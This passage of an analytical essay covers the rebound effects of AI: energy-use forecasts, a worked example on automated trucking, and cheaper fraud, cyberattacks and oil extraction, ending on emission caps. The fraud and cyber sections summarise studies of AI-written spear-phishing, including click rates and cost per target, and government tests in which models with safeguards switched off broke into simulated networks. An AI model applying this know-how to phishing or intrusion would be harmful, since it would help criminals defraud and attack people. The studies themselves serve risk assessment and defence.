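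Some of the borrowed numbers also measure something other than growth in activity. One of the main sources for that growth is Harry Saunders's estimate of 55% for American manufacturing, which is a rebound percentage. The forecast by He and colleagues treats it as a 55% increase in activity. Suppose AI takes over a task and cuts the energy per unit by 36%, their median for such tasks. With a rebound of 55%, activity would grow by 31% and energy use would fall by 16%. With 55% more activity, energy use would fall by only 1%.

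In another version, He and colleagues convert rebound into activity correctly, which halves the total increase in energy use to 1.08 quads. Industry and transport still use more energy. Rebound raises energy use only when it exceeds 100%, and none of the borrowed rebound figures do, so these increases must come from the multipliers.

Doubling the response of industry is hard to justify. Factories probably respond more strongly to lower costs than offices do, but Saunders's estimate already describes factories. He et al. cite Saunders's study as support for both the basic growth in activity and the multiplier, which seems to count the same response twice.

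Studies of road travel cited in the forecast put the long-run rebound for transport at about 32%. Applying that figure directly would leave 68% of the expected saving, and exposed energy use would fall by about 0.5 quads instead of rising by 1.12. This wouldn't improve the forecast, because those studies mostly concern cheaper fuel, while AI could also save drivers' wages. People given a free chauffeur travelled far more than fuel studies would have predicted. Transport may well use more energy, but the forecast doesn't estimate how much cheaper it will become.

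Readers can't judge whether the assumed growth is plausible without knowing how much AI lowers costs. If AI lowered the cost of the exposed activities in industry by 20% and firms passed the full reduction on to customers, 55% growth would require a price elasticity of about 1.9. If AI lowered costs by 10%, the elasticity would have to be about 4.1, which is very high for a whole industry. For growth just to cancel the energy saving, the elasticities would have to be about 0.9 and 1.8, respectively.

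The energy savings are also uncertain. The assumed range of 10–55% for tasks that AI takes over rests partly on studies in which lawyers and radiologists saved time rather than energy. If the true savings are smaller, less growth would cancel them. The breakeven row in the table is therefore more useful than the total of 2.16 quads, because anyone with better data on savings and sales can check an industry against it.

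### Forecasts based on economic growth

Other researchers start from the whole economy and estimate how much more energy people would use if AI made them richer. The IEA did this for 2035. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), simulated the years to 2030. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) extended a standard climate-economy model to 2100 and considered two paths, one where AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did and one where its effect is similar to that of the Industrial Revolution.

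| Forecast | Effect of AI on the world economy | Effect on energy use or emissions |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2035 | GDP 1.3–3.8% higher | Energy use 0.9–2.6% higher |
| Bogmans and colleagues, 2030 | Annual GDP growth 0.5 points faster | Emissions 1.2% higher |
| Ye and colleagues, 2100, modest growth | Income per person grows by 2.1% a year instead of 1.8% | Emissions 23% higher |
| Ye and colleagues, 2100, rapid growth | Income per person grows by 4.1% a year instead of 1.8% | Emissions 80% higher |

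#### The IEA's forecast for 2035

The GDP figures in the IEA's forecast come from the OECD. Its economists began with experiments on how much faster people work with AI, estimated the productivity gain in each industry and followed the effects through international trade. The IEA put the higher GDP into its energy models for each major economy. The result was an additional 6–19 exajoules (EJ) a year, roughly the current energy demand of the United Kingdom at the low end and Japan at the high end. An exajoule is slightly less than a quad. (The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the report, gives the increase in energy use as 1–4%, which is probably the range for GDP.)

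Energy use rises by about 0.7% for every 1% of additional GDP, which matches the lower of the two comparisons between countries above. The IEA expects much of the growth to come from services, such as finance and software, and from rich countries, where higher incomes add less to energy use. Energy demand per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. Even so, in the high-growth case, AI would stop the decline in these countries' total energy demand.

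The forecast depends on how much AI is expected to raise GDP, and estimates vary widely. The IEA cites one by the economist Daron Acemoglu of 0.9–1.6% over ten years and another by Goldman Sachs of 7%. If energy use rises by 0.7% for every 1% increase in GDP, the Goldman Sachs estimate implies about 5% more energy use. That ratio may not hold if growth becomes much faster than any on record. In one scenario the IEA mentions, the economy grows by 18% a year once AI can do everything people can.

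The same ratio gives a rough check on the forecast by He and colleagues. Their 2.16 quads would be a 6% increase for the three American sectors, more than twice the top of the IEA's global range. They assume full adoption and the IEA doesn't, so the forecasts don't contradict each other, but the gap is another reason to suspect that the demand multipliers are too high.

#### The IMF's model

Bogmans and colleagues study only the side effects of data centre growth, and they assume the growth itself. They take forecasts of data centre electricity use from the consultancy McKinsey and the bank JP Morgan, in which demand grows by 22% a year in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China. In a general equilibrium model with 25 regions and 36 industries, they then make the information technology sector more productive until the sector uses as much electricity as forecast. They do not model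 how a factory or an office changes when it adopts AI.

In 2030, American emissions would be 5.5% higher than without AI, and global emissions 1.2% higher. The additional emissions from 2025 to 2030 would total 1.7 billion tonnes, or 1.3 billion if governments subsidise more wind and solar power. Using a median estimate of $39 per tonne, Bogmans and colleagues value the damage at up to $66 billion, or 1.7% of the increase in GDP. At $84 per tonne, the 2025 figure from the climate model that Ye and colleagues extend, the damage would be about 3.7% of the increase.

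AI could also reduce energy use in some industries by making electricity more expensive for them. In the model, if power companies don't build additional transmission lines for AI, data centres compete with other customers for the available electricity, and annual growth in energy-intensive manufacturing in the United States is 0.3 percentage points lower.

#### Emissions in 2100

Ye and colleagues estimate that, on the modest path, economic growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2100 and computing adds 9.9 billion, while useful applications of AI offset part of the increase. Total emissions rise from 61.8 to 76.2 billion tonnes, which adds 0.1°C to global warming. On the rapid path, they reach 111.1 billion tonnes and warming is 0.8°C higher. To prevent any increase, AI applications would have to cut the world's emissions per dollar of output by about 28% on the modest path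 and 90% on the rapid one.

These totals depend heavily on weak climate policy. The carbon price in this scenario starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 by 2100. The computing figure for the rapid path, 40.4 billion tonnes, is about as much carbon dioxide as the world emits today. Ye and colleagues assume that AI equipment causes more emissions per dollar than other equipment, and don't model power stations or chips. Over 75 years of fast growth, that assumption leads to huge emissions. A switch to clean electricity would remove most of them.

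The growth effect is more informative, because most accounts of AI's footprint leave it out. It doesn't depend on how much electricity a chip uses, and on the modest path it is larger than the effect of computing. But it too shrinks as energy gets cleaner. The IEA concludes that energy policy and technology will affect future energy demand much more than any boost AI gives to growth.

### How much energy AI could save

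The IEA also produced the most widely quoted estimate of AI's benefits for the climate. It estimates that companies could save about 14 EJ of energy in 2035 if they everywhere adopted existing AI applications, such as software that controls industrial processes, manages heating in buildings or plans delivery routes. OGN's *Digital Transformation*, an article in the oil and gas trade press, puts the corresponding cut in emissions at 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly five times the emissions of data centres in the IEA's main projection.

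The IEA calls this a potential and leaves it out of its main scenarios. It extrapolated the results of case studies to entire sectors, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. Reaching the potential would require very widespread adoption within ten years. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest obstacle, and much equipment isn't connected to any network that AI software could use. Regulation and mistrust also slow adoption.

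Rebound would reduce the saving further, a risk the IEA mentions but does not estimate. If rebound cancelled half of the expected saving, as many of the economy-wide studies suggest, 7 EJ would remain.

Comparing the saving only with data centres also leaves out economic growth. The IEA estimates the growth effect at 6–19 EJ, a range that includes the 14 EJ, so on these figures AI could raise or lower world energy use. The IEA warns against adding the estimates together, because some are much less certain than others. They may also overlap, since a factory that saves gas becomes more productive, and that gain could already be counted in the higher GDP.

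### A worked example: automated trucking

A forecast for a single industry can use the formula from the section on arithmetic, with assumptions that are easier to check. Suppose a long truck journey costs $1,000: $400 for the driver's wages, $250 for fuel, and $350 for the truck and everything else. AI plans better routes and drives the truck on motorways. This saves 8% of the fuel, worth $20, and $180 in wages after subtracting the cost of the equipment. The cost of the journey falls by 20%, and fuel per tonne-kilometre (one tonne of goods carried one kilometre) falls by 8%.

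The fuel saving has some basis in evidence. The parcel company UPS saved 8–10% of its fuel with route-planning software, in a study that He and colleagues cite. The other numbers are invented.

The breakeven elasticity is ln(0.92) ÷ ln(0.8), or 0.37. The table shows how the trucks' total fuel use changes if haulage firms pass on all or half of the cost reduction.

| Price elasticity of demand | All passed on (price falls 20%) | Half passed on (price falls 10%) |
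|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8% | −8% |
| 0.3 | −2% | −5% |
| 0.5 | +3% | −3% |
| 1.0 | +15% | +2% |
| 1.5 | +29% | +8% |

If the firms pass on only half the reduction, the breakeven elasticity rises to 0.79. Haulage firms may struggle to keep prices up for long once competitors have the same technology, so the first column is probably the better guide to the long run.

Most of the cost reduction comes from wages. If AI only planned the routes, fuel use would fall by 8% per tonne-kilometre but the price would fall by 2%, and the breakeven elasticity would be about 4.1. Route planning alone would therefore almost certainly save fuel. A combined figure for "AI in freight" would not show this difference.

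A driverless truck is also cheaper to send out empty, as the chauffeurs' solo trips suggest. If more empty journeys added 5% to the fuel used per tonne-kilometre, the saving would shrink from 8% to about 3%, and the breakeven elasticity would drop to 0.16.

#### Freight taken from the railways

Cheaper trucking would also attract goods that now travel by train, which uses much less fuel per tonne-kilometre. Suppose the railways carry half as much freight as trucks and use a quarter as much fuel per tonne-kilometre. In the next table, the elasticity covers only new freight, and the freight that trucks take from the railways is added separately. The percentages are changes in the fuel used by trucks and trains together.

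| Share of rail freight that moves to trucks | New freight has an elasticity of 0.3 | New freight has an elasticity of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.4% | +13.3% |
| 5% | 0.0% | +14.8% |
| 10% | +1.5% | +16.3% |
| 20% | +4.5% | +19.3% |

At an elasticity of 0.3, automation saves a little fuel if the railways keep their freight, but losing 5% of it eliminates the saving.

Forecasters can easily count this shift twice, because an elasticity estimated from truck traffic usually already includes the goods that came from trains. If it does, the forecaster only has to subtract the fuel the trains no longer burn. Suppose the 20% price cut raises truck traffic from 100 to 125 units, and half of the added freight used to go by rail. The trucks burn 15 more units of fuel, but the trains burn about 3 fewer, so the total rises by about 12. Before using a published elasticity, a forecaster has to find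 out whether it includes freight that came from rail.

### A procedure for other industries

The same steps work for any product or service:

1. Choose an activity that can be counted, such as tonne-kilometres or tonnes of steel, and estimate the harm that each unit causes now.
2. Estimate how AI changes the harm per unit. Include the electricity that the AI system uses and side effects such as empty journeys.
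3. Estimate how far AI lowers the full cost, including wages, and how much of the reduction will reach buyers.
4. Calculate the breakeven elasticity and compare it with estimates for the whole market, preferably from a price change of similar size.
5. Subtract the harm from activities that the extra sales replace, and add the harm from any that grow alongside them.
6. Scale the result by how much of the industry will have adopted AI by the date of the forecast.

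If the plausible demand elasticities fall on both sides of the breakeven value, the forecaster should report that it is unknown whether energy use will rise or fall. Reporting an average would overstate what is known. This applies to automated trucking unless better estimates of demand become available.

The effect is easier to forecast for steel. The IEA estimates that existing AI tools could cut energy costs by 3–10% in industries such as steel and aluminium. If energy is a fifth of a steelmaker's costs and AI saves 5% of it, steel gets 1% cheaper and the breakeven elasticity is about 5.1, so energy use would very probably fall. If AI also saved enough labour to make the total cost reduction 4%, the breakeven elasticity would be about 1.3, and a fall would be less certain. He et al. forecast an increase in energy use for industry as a whole, but much of industry's energy goes into making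 basic materials like these, so energy use may fall instead where AI mainly improves the production process itself.

#### The data that would help most

In the trucking example, the forecast is more sensitive to the cost reduction and the elasticity than to the fuel saving. With an elasticity of 1.0 and full pass-through, raising the fuel saving from 8% to 10%, the upper end of what UPS measured, lowers the forecast from +15% to +12.5%. With the saving held at 8%, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 1.0 moves the forecast from −2% to +15%, and raising the cost reduction from 10% to 30%, at an elasticity of 1.0, moves it from +2% to +31%. Better engineering estimates of fuel savings would therefore add little until researchers know how much cheaper freight will become and how customers will respond.

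He and colleagues agree that how demand responds matters more than finer detail about which jobs AI can do. They want statistical agencies to ask about AI in their surveys of energy use in buildings, factories and freight. Their own figures for buildings and factories come from American surveys from 2018, before companies could use modern language models. New surveys should also record prices and output, because a factory that uses AI and burns more gas may have become less efficient or may be selling more.

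Even with good surveys, researchers would have trouble separating the effect of AI from other causes of growth, because expanding companies may be the first to adopt it. Staggered adoption would allow a better comparison. For example, if regulators allow driverless trucks on some routes a few years before others, researchers could compare freight rates, tonnage and fuel use on the two groups of routes. They would need records from all the haulage firms and railways serving those routes, because one firm's growth may come entirely from customers it took from competitors.

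## Cheaper fraud, cyberattacks and fossil fuel extraction

An automated truck may save enough fuel per journey to offset some extra traffic. AI brings no such offset in fraud, because the harm is the victim's loss, which AI does not reduce. In the formula for total harm, a is therefore zero, and any increase in successful frauds raises the total. An extra fraud also benefits only the criminal, whereas extra T-shirts are worth something to their buyers. Much the same is true of cyberattacks. People do benefit from oil and gas, but drilling a well more cheaply doesn't reduce the pollution from burning each barrel of oil.

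The harm AI adds depends on how much criminals and oil companies expand when their costs fall, and on what else limits them.

### AI-written scam messages

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking on a link, by sending harmless versions to volunteers. 54% of recipients clicked on the link in a personalised email written by AI, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic email. The experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so the true rates for AI and the experts could easily differ by 20 percentage points.

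AI had done worse a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails people wrote using expert rules. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people ranked personalised text messages and often found GPT-4's more convincing than those written by people. But that pilot study recorded what people said they would click on, which may differ from what they would do on a busy day.

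AI's larger advantage is cost. The 2024 phishing experiment estimated that building an automated system cost $16,120, for about 260 hours of an engineer's time. That is $3.22 per target for 5,000 targets and 16 cents per target for 100,000. Above roughly 5,000 targets, AI was more profitable than human experts, even if the experts earned low foreign wages. Coding tools have improved since then, so the building cost is probably lower today. According to *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, automated research on victims could make personalised messages about as quick to produce as a mass mailing. Fraudsters could then send convincing messages to many people instead of only a few.

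However, the profit estimates depend on how often a click leads to revenue, which the experiment could not measure. Real emails also probably get fewer clicks than those in experiments.

### Reported losses

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025 (SecureWorld, *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, 2026), 26% more than in 2024 (AARP). Complaints to the FBI rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597 (HCC, *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*), so most of the increase in losses came from more complaints rather than larger losses per complaint.

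For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses. Even if none of those frauds would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase in losses since 2024.

SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI agrees that the figure may be too low, since victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote to them. But the figure covers all reported frauds that involved AI, including any that would have happened without it. If a gang replaces a human writer with a chatbot and cheats the same number of people, the AI figure rises but total harm stays the same. The additional harm from AI could therefore be larger or smaller than $893 million.

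Losses were already growing quickly before criminals had good language models, so the rise in total losses doesn't prove that AI increased fraud. Losses rose about 2.5-fold between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. They doubled over the next three years. Cryptocurrency is another possible cause. Scams involving it cost Americans a record $11.36 billion in 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, more than half of all reported losses. A larger share of victims may also have reported their losses.

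In Australia, by contrast, reported scam losses fell by 26% in 2024, from A$2.74 billion to A$2.03 billion, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. The government had set up the centre in 2023 to help banks, phone companies and police stop scams. Fraudsters could use the same language models against Australians as against Americans, so either AI added little to losses that year or other changes outweighed it, but one year of data from one country isn't enough to tell which.

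A better test would compare groups that AI affected differently. For example, clumsy translation used to protect speakers of some smaller languages from foreign fraudsters. If their losses have grown much faster since 2023 than English speakers' losses, and the difference doesn't show up in frauds that need no writing, AI would be a likely cause.

### Which step of a fraud is scarce?

A fraudster has to find a victim, make contact, win the victim's trust, receive a payment and move the money before a bank or the police can recover it. Cheaper messages help with only some of these steps. The costs below are invented, for one successful fraud:

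| Step | Without AI | AI writes the messages | AI also holds the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and contacting victims | $100 | $10 | $10 |
| Winning their trust | $300 | $300 | $30 |
| Receiving and moving the money | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| **Total** | **$1,000** | **$910** | **$640** |

Messages have become 90% cheaper, which makes the whole fraud only 9% cheaper. If the number of frauds responds to their full cost with an elasticity of 1, it rises by about 10%. Applying the same elasticity to the price of messages alone would give a tenfold increase. Once AI also holds the conversations, the number of frauds rises by 56%.

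If criminals can't expand the last step of a fraud at all, the number of frauds can't grow. In 2012 the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that this was true of bank password theft. Thieves had plenty of passwords but too few "mules", people who let stolen money pass through their accounts, so stealing more passwords would have gained them little. Cheaper messages could still do some harm, because a gang that can move only 50 payments a month would use them to look for richer victims.

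Cryptocurrency has probably loosened this bottleneck, since a victim can send it straight to the fraudster and no bank can reverse the transfer. Investment scams cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025, more than any other type of internet crime the FBI lists, and ASIS International reports that 72% of them involved cryptocurrency. Criminals still have to turn it into ordinary money without getting caught, but for many of these scams the scarcer input may now be the patience to keep up a friendship or romance until the victim invests. Language models are good at this kind of conversation. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, over two-thirds of the total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

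The bottleneck argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on the price of a message, but it applies less to AI that can run most of a con. It also suggests that prevention might work best after the first message. Since 2024, the FBI has been contacting people while they are still falling for a cryptocurrency scam, and these warnings work however little the first message cost to write. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI has notified over 8,000 victims and saved them more than $500 million, or about $60,000 per person.

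### Cheaper cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has measured the cost of an attack more directly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

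| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cost fell by 61% between the last two models. The step before that was probably more important, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so there is no earlier cost from which to calculate a percentage. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a much weaker network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Demand for attacks could jump when models first succeed at them, much as Jevons expected farmers to buy steam ploughs once the ploughs could compete with horses.

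Criminals' costs would differ from these because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The costs also cover only the use of the model. The bottleneck argument applies to extortionists too, since they still have to choose a victim and collect the ransom, but not to a government that wants to steal secrets or cut off another country's electricity.

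Safeguards matter less once criminals can run a model of similar ability on their own computers. In its tests, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by less than in 2025, when it measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that this result did not show whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

#### Cheaper defence

A model that can find a way into a network can also show the owner what to fix. Software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) reports these figures in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, an article on the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The centre expects defenders to keep a structural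 advantage if they invest in it, because they control and can change the systems under attack.

But a patch protects only those who install it. Even hackers linked to governments often get in through flaws that already have a patch. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises senior NCSC official Dave Chismon's explanation of why defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. An attacker's software can easily check whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked, and a faulty patch may shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each change. AI has made flaws much cheaper to find but has done less to speed up repairs on working systems, which gives attackers an advantage for now.

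The record so far is short. In September and again in early November 2026, officials and experts had seen a surge in patching but no comparable rise in attacks. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all the incidents.

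The reports do not necessarily conflict. Attacks that use AI can increase while the total number of attacks hardly changes, if hackers are only switching tools. The rise may also be too recent to appear in the earlier assessments.

#### What would show the net effect

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. If AI triples the attempts, better defence has to cut the success rate by two-thirds to keep the total constant. A count of AI-assisted attempts or of patches is therefore a poor measure of harm.

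Researchers would need consistent records of successful break-ins and the damage they caused, whether or not anyone noticed that AI was used. Voluntary reports are a poor source because companies have reasons to keep quiet and may become more willing to report as the subject gets attention. Insurance claims and mandatory incident reports would be better. Data on how long organisations take to patch a flaw and how soon attackers exploit it would also help. If the time to exploit is shrinking faster than the time to patch, attackers are gaining on defenders.

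As with driverless trucks, a staggered introduction could help isolate the effect of AI defence. The UK is building a national network of defensive AI agents called Cyber Shield. If similar organisations received it in random order, comparing their losses would show how much it helps. If the most threatened organisations received it first, they might suffer more attacks than the others even though it worked. Even with a random order, the comparison would not account for attackers who moved on to unprotected companies, so total losses would also need to be measured.

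### The 10–20% figure for oil and gas

A widely repeated estimate is that AI could cut the cost of upstream oil and gas production (exploration, drilling and extraction) by 10–20%. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, attribute this range to an industry analysis of "AI and digitalisation" and warn that the savings could increase demand for fossil fuels.

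The figure comes from *Digitalization and Energy* (IEA, 2017), which estimated the effect of using existing digital technologies, such as sensors and automated drilling rigs, more widely, rather than the effect of AI. The report described AI as "still in its infancy" and listed it among longer-term options. The IEA based the range on conversations with oil companies and their suppliers, some of whom were selling the technology, and noted that few detailed estimates existed. Oil IT Journal's *IEA study on ‘Digitalization and energy'*, a trade review, dismissed the report as "a compilation of observations and imaginings". Companies have adopted some of these technologies since 2017, so today's costs already reflect part of the saving.

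Newer estimates are not much more certain. In *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, the IEA says cost reductions from AI are hard to quantify beyond individual case studies. *Transforming oil and gas operations with AI*, in Oil Review Middle East, reports an IEA estimate that AI could cut the cost of a new deepwater project by up to 10%. AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, reports that Devon Energy, an American producer, has reduced its drilling costs by 12% and the cost of preparing wells for production by 15%. But Devon also changed the design of its wells and began fracturing several at once, so the savings can't all be attributed to AI.

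Consultancies forecast AI's total value to the oil and gas industry, rather than how much it reduces costs. McKinsey puts that value at $230 billion a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *AI could unlock $230 billion in annual upstream oil and gas value*. JPT's *Rystad Puts Benefits of Digitalization, AI in Upstream Oil and Gas* reports an estimate of nearly $500 billion over five years, which is less than half of McKinsey's annual figure when averaged per year. Rystad's total includes the value of extra production, so dividing it by the industry's costs would exaggerate the cost reduction.

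### From lower costs to more oil

Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel and AI lowers the cost of producing it by $7, which is 10% of the price. At an unchanged price, producers would gain as much per barrel as from a 10% price rise. If their supply elasticity is 0.5 (they produce 0.5% more when the price rises by 1%), they will want to pump 5% more. But buyers will take more oil only if it gets cheaper. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the market balances when the price has fallen by 5%. Buyers then want 2.5% more oil, and producers, who keep the other half of the saving, are willing to supply it. In general, for small changes:

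rise in output = s × (es × ed) ÷ (es + ed)

Here s is the cost reduction as a percentage of the price, es is the supply elasticity and ed is the demand elasticity. The elasticities in the table are illustrative.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Fall in price (s = 10%) | Rise in output (s = 10%) | Rise in output (s = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
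| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The first row is closer to the short run, because companies need years to develop a new field and drivers don't replace their cars as soon as petrol gets cheaper. In every row, output rises by much less than costs fall, because either supply or demand can limit the increase.

A 10% cut in production costs usually saves less than 10% of the price, because the price also covers taxes, transport and a return for investors. The effect on output depends on the saving on barrels that were barely worth producing, since companies would pump the cheapest oil anyway. If producing one of those barrels costs $45 and it sells for $70, a 10% cut saves $4.50, or 6.4% of the price. If supply and demand both have an elasticity of 0.5, output then rises by 1.6%.

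The world uses roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, so even a small percentage increase is a large quantity. Burning another 2.5% would release about 0.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than data centres would emit in 2035 in the IEA's main projection. Emissions would rise by less if the oil replaced other fossil fuels, if OPEC countries cut production to support the price, or if a cap limited total emissions. The formula also holds demand for oil constant, but AI may reduce it by making clean energy cheaper. According to the IEA, about 1% of energy patents mention AI, and the share is similar for fossil fuels and clean energy.

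AI can also make more oil recoverable. In 2017, the IEA estimated that digital technologies could increase technically recoverable oil and gas by about 5%. Critics of a newer AI tool warn of a trillion extra barrels and 400 billion tonnes of emissions. But the extra oil would add to emissions only if companies could sell it at a profit, and Energi Media's *A trillion more barrels of oil* lists reasons why they may leave much of it in the ground, including low prices, competition from renewables and the expense of extraction.

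#### Efficiency and methane

Oil companies reply that AI makes their own operations cleaner. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, expects AI to reduce energy use by 5–10% at its pilot sites and to help prevent leaks. Other producers use it to burn off less unwanted gas, according to S&P Global's *Oil companies race for AI edge in upstream projects*. AI can also help search satellite data for leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Oil Review Middle East reports that leaks cause around 20% of the sector's methane emissions and that companies can usually repair them quickly.

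If burning a barrel of oil causes 80 units of warming and producing it causes 20, using AI to cut production emissions by 10% lowers the barrel's total from 100 units to 98. If output also grows by 2.5%, total warming still rises by about 0.5%. Production emissions per barrel would have to fall by about 12% to offset that growth, or by about 24% if output grew by 5%.

ADNOC's energy savings would not be enough. But if companies also repaired every leak, they would save another 2 units per barrel, and total harm would stay the same or fall slightly. So the industry's reply has some force when output grows by only a few percent, provided companies repair the leaks and would not have done so without AI. It is weaker as a defence of using AI to lower extraction costs, because a company can use AI to find leaks without using it to drill more wells.

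## Limits on the total: emission caps, fishing quotas and water rights

An oil company that repairs its methane leaks reduces the harm from each barrel, but it can cancel the improvement by selling more barrels. A cap on total emissions prevents this. If a government limits an industry to 100 million tonnes a year and enforces the limit, emissions can't exceed it, however cheap production becomes.

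Governments often divide a cap into permits that companies can trade. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to one that can't. In the earlier T-shirt example, AI lowers the cost from $10 to $7, and sales rise from 100 to 120. Suppose each T-shirt used to cause one unit of harm and the government issues permits for 100 units. The outcome depends on how much cleaner production has become:

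| Fall in harm per T-shirt | Total harm without a cap | Total harm with the cap | T-shirts sold with the cap | Price with the cap | Permit cost per T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 100 | 100 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| 10% | 108 | 100 | 111 | $8.10 | $1.10 |
| 20% | 96 | 96 | 120 | $7.00 | $0 |

In the top row, AI saves only labour. The industry can't sell extra T-shirts, so the price stays at $10. The $3 saving goes to whoever issued or owned the permits (the government, if it auctioned them). If production also becomes 10% cleaner, the industry can sell 11 more T-shirts within the same cap, and permits get cheaper. Efficiency lowers the cost of meeting the limit but leaves the total unchanged. In the bottom row, total harm is already below the cap, so permits are worthless.

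The cap in the top row makes society better off only if each T-shirt does more than $1.50 of damage, the threshold calculated earlier.

A binding cap rules out backfire, but it also stops individual savings from reducing the total, because someone else uses the spare permits. By the usual formula, rebound is exactly 100%. The total falls only when the government lowers the cap, and efficiency makes that cheaper.

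A cap can fail because it is too loose to restrict anyone, because production moves to places it doesn't cover (leakage), or because nobody checks whether companies obey it. Past limits on emissions, fishing, water use and deforestation have had all three problems.

### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

In 1990 the US Congress capped power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The programme covered the dirtiest coal plants from 1995 and nearly all large fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Its long-term limit of 8.95 million tons a year was about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. Instruments in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously. Owners whose plants emitted more than their permits allowed had to pay $2,000 per excess ton and give up permits from the following year.

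Schmalensee and Stavins (2013) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that SO2 emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. If coal plants produced nearly all of these emissions, emissions per unit of coal power fell by almost half.

The cap caused only part of the fall in emissions. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest, so some plants would have switched to it without the cap. The cheap coal also helped keep permit prices well below most forecasts, as one would expect under a cap. Later, stricter rules for particular states and plants pushed emissions far below the national limit, to about 5 million tons by 2010. The cap remained in force but no longer restricted anyone, and permits soon became almost worthless.

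### The EU Emissions Trading System

The European Union's carbon market caps greenhouse gas emissions from power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe. Emissions in the sectors it covers have halved since 2005, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. In 2025 emissions from fossil-fuel power generation fell by 0.4% while total electricity generation rose by 1.7%.

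Much of the long-term fall has other causes, including subsidies for renewable energy and weak industrial growth. For example, emissions from German industry fell by 5.5% in 2025, which *European emissions trading*, by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), attributes largely to the weak economy. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimates that emissions between 2008 and 2016 were 3.8% lower than they would have been without the system.

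The cap was too loose for most of that period. After the financial crisis of 2008, factories produced less and needed fewer permits (called allowances) than the EU had issued. Companies built up a large surplus, and in 2013 an allowance for one tonne at times cost less than €5.

#### Extra electricity for data centres

Suppose gas plants emit another 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to power a new data centre in Frankfurt. Their owners have to buy 400,000 more EU allowances, which pushes up the price until other companies, such as steelmakers, have cut their emissions by the same amount. If the cap is fixed, total emissions under it do not rise. However, the cap does not cover the factories in Asia that make the data centre's chips, and a high allowance price could lead some operators to build outside the EU.

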